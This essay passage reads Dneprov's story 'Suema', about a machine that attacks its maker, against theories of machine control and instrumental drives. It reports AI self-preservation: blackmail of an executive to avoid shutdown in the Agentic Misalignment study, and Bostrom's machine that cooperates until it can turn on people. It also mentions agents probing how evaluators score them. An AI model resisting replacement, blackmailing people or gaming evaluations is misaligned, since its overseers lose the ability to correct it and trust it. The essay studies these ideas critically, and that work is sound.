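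Pavlov's theory also suggests that she could learn the rule. A dog can learn to respond to one tone and hold back at a similar one if food follows only the first. The engineer could have started such lessons when he woke from his nap to find Suema studying him, but he let the matter drop. Lessons can also go wrong, as Urm's did, and nobody can safely teach a machine about scalpels by letting it make mistakes.

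### Wiener's warning

Norbert Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) uses the image of a car differently. In his example, the driver sees the danger too late and hits a wall before he can stop, even though the brakes may work perfectly.

Wiener argued that a machine made by people need not remain under their control. Checkers programs that learned could already beat their programmers after ten to twenty hours of play and training. Machines also worked so fast that people might not understand what one was doing until it had finished. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which a patient may have sound muscles but cannot stand because he cannot sense the position of his body. Similarly, a person with a working off switch may not know when to use it.

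This applies to the engineer, although Suema's speed mattered less than his failure to understand the warning signs. She was too quick for him in the last few seconds, but she had been staring and talking about the secret of the brain for days. By then he was used to her strange remarks and ignored them.

An internal brake would avoid the problem of slow reactions, because it would work as fast as Suema does. But Wiener also argued that if people cannot interfere with a machine in time, they must be sure they have given it the purpose they really want and not "a colorful imitation of it". His example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. When the engineer convinced Suema that the secret of higher nervous activity mattered most, he meant that it was important for science, and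 he assumed that nobody would kill him to solve it. If he gives the next Suema the same purpose and adds a brake, the brake will have to block every harmful way of pursuing it, including ways he has not thought of.

Wiener saw a further difficulty, which he compared to slavery. Owners want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but Wiener thought complete intelligence and complete subservience were incompatible. Suema was useful partly because she disagreed with the engineer and followed her own questions. A brake strong enough to make her fully obedient might also make her a worse scientist. But it would not have to, since many human scientists do original work without harming their colleagues.

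### The missing feelings

Suema offers another explanation well before the attack, when she says that the engineer must have overlooked something if she cannot feel love, fear or pain. He only shrugs. Later, with the scalpel in her hand, she describes fear and pain as "unpleasant sensations" and tries to reassure him by saying that he will soon die of a disease anyway. She knows what the words refer to, but she doesn't understand why the news wouldn't comfort him.

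On this view, she needs a reason not to attack more than she needs a brake. Most people who live with a friend never have to restrain themselves from opening his skull, because they do not want to. SFF Remembrance similarly interprets Urm as a robot that is amoral because its makers gave it an interest in objects but none in ethics.

The feelings on Suema's list may not have been enough. Understanding pain doesn't stop a torturer from inflicting it. If Suema could feel fear, she might fear being switched off, and that could make her more dangerous. She would need to care about what happens to the engineer, and of the three feelings she asks about, only love comes close to that. She may also already have some feelings, since she says she is offended after he disconnects her, and she screams when he breaks the sphere.

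The engineer never returns to her remark. He can imagine how to start building a brake, but he has no idea how to make a machine care about anyone.

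## The attack read as a case of instrumental drives

Suema's lack of a brake explains why she didn't stop the attack, but not why she began it. Fifty years after the story appeared, a theory about machine goals offered the logic that the engineer could not find. According to this theory, a machine can attack its maker without malice, because the attack helps it reach its goal.

### The theory

The theory depends on the distinction between final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with something else. People with very different final goals often share instrumental ones. For example, a man who wants a boat and a man who wants to endow a hospital both need money.

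The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro applied this to machines in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008). His first example is a robot built only to play chess. Unless its designers take special care, it will resist anyone who tries to switch it off, because it can't win games while it is off. It will also try to get more computing power, because that helps it win. Omohundro argued that advanced systems of many kinds would tend to improve themselves, act rationally, protect themselves, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. They would also guard their utility function, the measure by which they rank outcomes, and avoid fooling themselves with counterfeit success.

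He called these tendencies "drives" and expected them to appear unless something explicitly counteracted them. The engineer's brake would be one way to do that, so this explanation of the attack is compatible with the engineer's.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012). He argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent machine need not share human goals. He also argued for instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would tend to share some instrumental goals. He listed five: preserving themselves, keeping their present final goals, improving their own thinking, developing better technology, and acquiring resources.

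### Comparing the scenes

Neither paper mentions "Suema". Comparing the story with the theory first requires deciding what Suema's final goal is. At first she wants to make discoveries of her own. Once the engineer has convinced her that the secret of higher nervous activity matters most, she seems to treat uncovering it as her goal.

The dissection serves that goal directly, and machines with other goals would not generally need it. If the engineer had asked Suema to prove theorems, she would have had no reason to dissect him, but she would still have needed memory and had to stay switched on. The scenes that might show shared drives are therefore the ones surrounding the dissection.

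| Scene | Drive it resembles | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| She asks for arms and a way to move | Self-improvement | Well: they would help with almost any research |
| She complains that her memory is too small | Acquiring resources | Partly: she never asks for more |
| She saves memory space for the experiment | Using resources efficiently | Well |
| She knocks the engineer down when he runs for the switch | Self-preservation | Doubtful: she may only want to keep hold of him |
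| She pleads that she could be useful to mankind | Self-preservation | Partly: she then attacks again |

Suema's request for arms best fits the idea of an instrumental drive. She sees that she lacks something her goal requires and persuades the only person who can supply it.

Her complaint about memory starts the same way. The engineer says the sphere was big enough for his purposes, and in the translation printed by Yefremov and colleagues she answers, "For yours, perhaps. But not for mine." But she asks for nothing. The sphere stores information on its surface, so one of twice the diameter would hold four times as much. If she had a strong drive to acquire resources, she would surely have asked the engineer for a larger sphere, since he had already built her arms.

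The struggle over the switch is harder to interpret than it looks. It is unclear in the English text what the switch controls. It is probably Suema's power, since the engineer has disconnected her before. He is unlikely to be running for a light switch, because the lights are on until he smashes the sphere. But Suema has two reasons to stop him, since he could turn her off if he reached the switch, and she would lose her experimental subject if he got away from the bed. She would presumably have chased him just as fast if he had run for the door.

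An earlier scene also counts against a general fear of being switched off. After a day spent reading philosophy and Balzac, Suema says that she feels tired and that her coding generator is working poorly, and she asks the engineer to disconnect her. This is consistent with the theory, because a machine that expects to be on again in the morning, perhaps in better order, loses little by being off overnight. She does object to permanent destruction, when the engineer raises the bed end over her head.

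Her plea then takes the form one would expect from Omohundro's argument. She says she only wants to solve an important scientific problem, and asks the engineer to consider how useful she could be to mankind. She doesn't say that she is afraid or wants to live.

Her next move makes little sense as self-preservation. The engineer warns that he will smash her to pieces if she comes near him. She answers, "But I must!" and rushes at him. She could not finish the paper if he wrecked her, so she would have done better to retreat and wait until he fell asleep again. She seems to have fixed on the task and stopped weighing the risks, though perhaps she thinks his illness leaves her little time.

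### Where the match fails

Suema is also open about what she is doing. She studies the engineer in plain view for days, and on the night of the attack she wakes him and explains the experiment. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom warned of a machine that cooperates while it is weak and turns on people only when they can no longer stop it. Suema, by contrast, reveals her plan while her maker still has a chance to stop her.

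She does have some reason to talk. She wants to record the impulses in a living nervous system over several hours, which would be easier with a willing subject, so she appeals to the goal he has dedicated himself to. But she doesn't seem to consider tying him down first, even though she knows a good deal of medicine.

Suema doesn't seek wider power either. She doesn't copy herself, contact anyone outside or try to control more than one room. She hasn't even arranged for her own upkeep. The engineer has told nobody that she exists, and only he knows how to repair her. If she kills him, nobody will mend her coding generator or take her to the congress. A machine trying to stay in operation would have good reason to keep him alive, at least until it had found a replacement.

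The drives also don't explain her manner. She laughs at the engineer's bad memory, and after he disconnects her she asks whether he would treat her like that if she were his daughter. She laughs at him again just before she strikes with the scalpel. A reader could reasonably conclude that she is taking revenge, though she gives a scientific reason for everything she does that night.

### Are people projecting themselves onto machines?

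Suema's offended manner invites the objection that she is a human being in a metal casing. The Russian physicist and teacher Leonid Ashkinazi (2025) makes this objection to fear of AI in general, without discussing "Suema", in *Искусственный – это естественно, или против артифобии* ("The Artificial Is Natural, or Against Artiphobia"). He says that people want a powerful force to do everything for them and also to obey without question. They sense that these wishes conflict, become afraid, and attribute to AI the vile behaviour they see around them. But people behave as they do because they are products of a particular history, and AI has no such history. It can read about ours, but Ashkinazi thinks knowing about something has less influence than taking part in it.

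He explains the wish to live in the same way. It evolved because creatures without it did not survive. Nobody bred Suema for survival, so on this account she should have no instinct to protect herself.

This criticism is fair when applied to Suema's sulking and laughter, but it is weaker against the theory of instrumental drives, which assumes no instinct or selfishness. Omohundro's robot protects itself so that it can win at chess. Suema likewise needs no human history to see that she cannot record an experiment if her memory is full.

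Ashkinazi nearly concedes the point at the end of his essay, when he says that any shared resource creates danger. He thinks people and programs share only computer time, so the worst realistic outcome is that a program uses that time for its own purposes and stops serving us. That list of shared resources seems much too short, because a machine with a body also needs space, materials and electricity. In Suema's case, the disputed resource is the engineer's brain, which he needs to live.

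He also allows that an AI could be dangerous if it took on the damaged psychology of the person who raised it, citing Stanisław Lem's story "Ananke" as an example. This fits Suema fairly well. The engineer says that the idea of a self-improving machine haunted him and that he gave himself to it completely. He then raised her alone, on books and arguments. She may have learned from him to put the problem she is working on above everything else.

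### Good's intelligence explosion

In "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good described a much stronger form of self-improvement than the one in "Suema". He imagined a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

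Whether the process explodes depends on how each gain compares with the one before. If the first redesign adds one unit of ability and every later redesign adds half as much as the last, the gains are 1, ½, ¼ and so on, and the total never reaches 2. If each gain is at least as large as the last, the total grows without limit. Good expected something like the second case.

Suema's learning levels off for a simpler reason: her sphere fills up. Good's machines escape such limits by building their replacements.

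But her plans for the engineer's brain point towards Good's idea. Earlier, she tells him that people could build far better machines if they understood themselves thoroughly. With the scalpel in her hand, she says she will learn how a living organism "controls and perfects itself". She expects the dissection to lead to a better design, and a machine with that design might go on to find the next one. The experiment would serve two purposes, answering the question the engineer gave her and removing the main obstacle to machines like her. Dneprov never says whether the second purpose matters to her for its own sake.

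### The present dispute

Philosophers still disagree about how much instrumental convergence can prove. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) points out that Bostrom's statement of it contains two claims. One is that certain things, such as power, would help agents with many different goals. The other is that many agents are therefore likely to pursue them. The second doesn't follow from the first, because agents usually care about several things at once. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

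The fear that AI will take over depends on an even stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Thorstad argues that the leading defences of instrumental convergence do not establish this. He examines informal arguments and a group of mathematical theorems. The best known theorem, by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), is meant to show that most goals give an agent a reason to keep its options open.

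He accepts that developers will build machines whose goals are slightly wrong. A machine that gave slightly too much weight to people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to worry about it. To be catastrophic, a machine would have to give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or value some goal so highly that an achievable amount of success outweighed that disempowerment.

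Suema makes both mistakes on a small scale. She thinks the secret of the brain is worth a man's life, and she discounts that life because she believes he will soon be no use to anybody. But nothing in the story suggests that she would sacrifice humanity for her paper. She fits Thorstad's second claim, since she pursues things that would help with many goals, but her case doesn't support the stronger one.

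Thorstad also discusses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell that closely resembles Dneprov's plot. In it, people ask a future system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and within weeks it has given every living person tumours so that it can test drugs on them. Thorstad replies that a superintelligent machine need not have such a primitive understanding of its instructions. He put the case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model released in 2024, which responded that it would not infect anybody because the point of curing cancer was to end suffering and save lives.

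This is a good reply to the idea that a machine must take every order literally. It is less reassuring about a machine like Suema, who knows that the operation will hurt and kill the engineer. She begs his pardon and tries to calm him. She understands that he objects, but the experiment matters more to her. GPT-4o was also only answering a question, with no job to finish and no means of acting.

Aengus Lynch, Benjamin Wright, Caleb Larson and colleagues (2025) gave models both in *Agentic Misalignment*, a study by the AI company Anthropic. In a fictional firm, a model handled email and had instructions to promote American competitiveness. The model could learn from the emails that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and replace it, and that he was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1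 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, no model blackmailed him.

Direct instructions not to endanger people or exploit personal information, which are something like the engineer's brake, cut Claude Opus 4's rate from 96% to 37%. That is a large improvement, but a safety brake has to be far more reliable.

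The study is weaker evidence for instrumental drives than the rates suggest. The researchers arranged the emails so that blackmail was almost the only way out, and they knew of no such case in ordinary use. Many models also blackmailed when the emails said that the replacement would share their goals. On the instrumental theory, a model that believed this would have had little reason to resist, because its successor would carry on the work. Perhaps the models didn't believe it. Or perhaps they were doing what threatened characters do in many of the stories they had learned from. In that case, Ashkinazi is right that the selfishness comes from us but wrong to find this comforting, because a language model learns mostly from what people have written.

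Blackmail to avoid replacement is far from the permanent disempowerment of humanity, so the results don't refute Thorstad's main argument. They do show that a model's sensible answer to a moral question is poor evidence of what it will do when someone is in the way of its task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in August 2026 that agents involved in a security incident seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluators scored them.

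### Would a curious machine spare us?

Elon Musk has suggested that the right goal would make an AI safe. In a television interview in April 2023, he said that an AI that cared about understanding the universe would be unlikely to annihilate humans, because we are an interesting part of the universe. When he introduced his company xAI that July, he proposed making its AI "maximally curious" for much the same reason.

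The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2023) answered in *Contra the xAI Alignment Plan* that many scientists' curiosity about fruit flies rarely ends well for the flies. He added that nobody yet knew how to give an AI such an exact goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025), two longstanding critics of AI development, made a similar point about engineering in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They also argued that even an AI that wanted to understand the universe would have little reason to keep humans, because there are more efficient ways to turn matter into knowledge.

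Suema is a counterexample of a different kind, because she does find human beings extremely interesting, as Musk's premise requires. In the translation by Yefremov and colleagues, she tells the engineer that nothing on Earth combines mechanical, electrical and chemical processes as harmoniously as man does. She gives up her books to stand by his chair and look at him, and her interest puts him in danger.

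Musk's argument works only if a curious machine needs the thing it studies to stay intact. A naturalist who wants to know how wolves live together has to leave the pack alone, but an anatomist who wants to know how a wolf's heart works has to cut a wolf open. Suema is like the anatomist, because it wants to know what is inside a human.

Musk could reply that he was talking about the species. Suema means to kill only one man, who she believes is already dying, and she expects future generations to be grateful. A machine could find humanity too interesting to destroy and still kill individual people in its research. The story is a counterexample to the idea that curiosity would make a machine safe to live with, but not to the narrower claim that curiosity would prevent extinction. The number of people such a machine would kill depends on how much it could learn from the first, and Suema would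 probably have stopped at one because her memory had no room for a second.
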